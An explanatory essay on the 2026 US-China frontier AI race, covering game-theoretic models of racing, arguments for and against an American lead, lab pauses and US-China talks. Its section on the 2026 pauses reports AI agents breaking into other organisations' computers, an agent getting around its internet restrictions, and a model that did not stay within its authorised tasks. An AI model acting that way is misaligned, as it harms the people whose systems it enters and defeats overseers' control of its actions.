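The gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure. Abiri's figure of two percent comes from an early 2025 ranking based on users' votes and is now out of date. On a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 46.3 by the company's own account, as SiliconANGLE reported. This suggests a real American lead, but one index can't show how many months it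 amounts to, and Chinese companies may have better unreleased models.

Followers can also learn from the leader. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If copying is common, each new American model also helps Chinese developers, and American companies can't build a lasting lead just by moving faster.

The race may also extend beyond two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020. Most of them could never have afforded to build a frontier model at today's prices, but the ambition was widespread. When there are many developers, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

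### Is an American lead safer?

Supporters of an American lead argue that a country well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down when its systems become dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The argument matches the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a wider lead means more precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also gives it some support. In the model, a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology before catching up, provided that it isn't very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

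A government could try to secure the lead through a single large project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies. He argued that such a project would be safer and less prone to misuse than ones run by technology companies or individual states. Unlike many who favour a lead, he also wanted international safety inspections, which countries would have to accept to import the best chips, and eventually agreements with adversaries. He noted that enforcement might be easier than for nuclear technology, because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each restricted nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

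Others think a race defeats its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that countries would race because they believed superintelligence would give its first owner decisive power, and that this same belief is a reason not to start. A country that saw its rival about to gain that power might attack first. The winner could lose control of a system built in a hurry, and a government or company that kept control could use it to undermine democracy at home. They concluded that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other to keep to it.

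Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add the simpler objection that developers can safely build systems only up to the level that safety research has reached. Racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive. This objection holds if safety research needs calendar time, but it is weaker if better models speed up safety research as much as they speed up everything else.

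Even hostile governments may find it in their own interest to halt AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their choice depends partly on how much more the winner gains than the loser. A government has much less reason to accept that risk if it expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success than if it expects to be subordinate to that rival.

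The argument for a lead is further weakened because an American lead over China doesn't give any one American laboratory a lead over the others. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and that gap was close to zero whatever China did. Chip controls can widen the gap to the third or fourth team without making the first team any safer.

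Washington could use a national lead to improve safety by requiring all American developers to use some of the extra time for testing. The White House has resisted such rules while trying to extend the lead.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, American laboratories began to slow parts of their own work:

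- **18 August:** OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.
- **31 August:** Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
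- **Late September:** OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, as the Press Trust of India reported.
- **28 September:** The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

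A company that cared only about beating its rivals would not have paused. But the pauses are consistent with a high-risk race, in which Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader can gain from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. The pauses were also limited, since OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the first and second pauses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, soon voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own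 models over safety concerns.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Neither company promised to slow down alone, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. He considers three laboratories during a future period in which AI takes over more and more AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule holds all three to the pace that best serves their joint interest, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the risk is 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

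These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and 75 percent are starting assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is only 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the rule still helps, but less. If the risk is below roughly 12 percent, the model can't explain why laboratories would race as hard as Gan assumes.

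In the main scenario, even a common rule that delays the end of the period by at most a year cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Halving the value of a head start in the competition has nearly the same effect. Government can influence that value too, for example by spreading contracts among several suppliers instead of rewarding whoever is first.

### Who wants speed now?

By late September the White House was pressing for speed more openly than Anthropic or OpenAI. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His accord with the companies sets no limit on the pace of development. In Gan's model, an agreement like this doesn't slow the race. If it led every laboratory to devote five times the share of its computing to safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories would offset some of the gain by racing harder.

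Officials haven't publicly ordered a laboratory to train faster, and any company remains free to slow down. The government's refusal matters because companies can hardly set a common pace by themselves. Each would worry that the others would cheat, and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may break competition law. Gan points out that even the regular meetings on safety standards under the accord may raise such concerns. A secret pact among laboratories to slow down could be collusion in the ordinary legal sense, although critics of collusion fear that it speeds up development. Congress could remove the obstacle by setting the pace itself or by giving companies a narrow exemption from competition law.

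Sceptics doubt the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Gan's model gives some support to this suspicion. A common rule keeps every laboratory's place in the race and frees computing power from research, and the companies could use that power to serve paying customers. If the rule also made it harder for newcomers to train large models, the leaders would face less new competition as well.

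The pauses are evidence on the other side, because a shelved model earns nothing and gives rivals time to catch up. But they may also have protected OpenAI from lawsuits and further embarrassment, so they don't prove that its motives were selfless. A better test is whether the companies accept terms that hurt them. One such term is giving outside evaluators real access, which reduces a laboratory's secrecy. Publishing research findings at once would be a harder test. In Gan's model, this removes the incentive to race because nobody can get ahead. But it would also give the findings to foreign rivals, so a laboratory could have good reasons to refuse.

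### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump's government has been more willing to talk about risk with China than to limit American companies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

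Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda for US-China talks on AI on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. The talks were to move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the time of a summit on 18 and 19 November. Two days before that summit, Washington released its rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

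An alert channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might make later agreements easier to check, but neither limits how fast anyone builds AI. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that openness about unreleased models would do more to make restraint possible. However, both governments treat such information as a national secret or leave it to companies that guard it closely.

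As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China to slow frontier AI was publicly known. Trump and Xi had another chance to discuss one that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.
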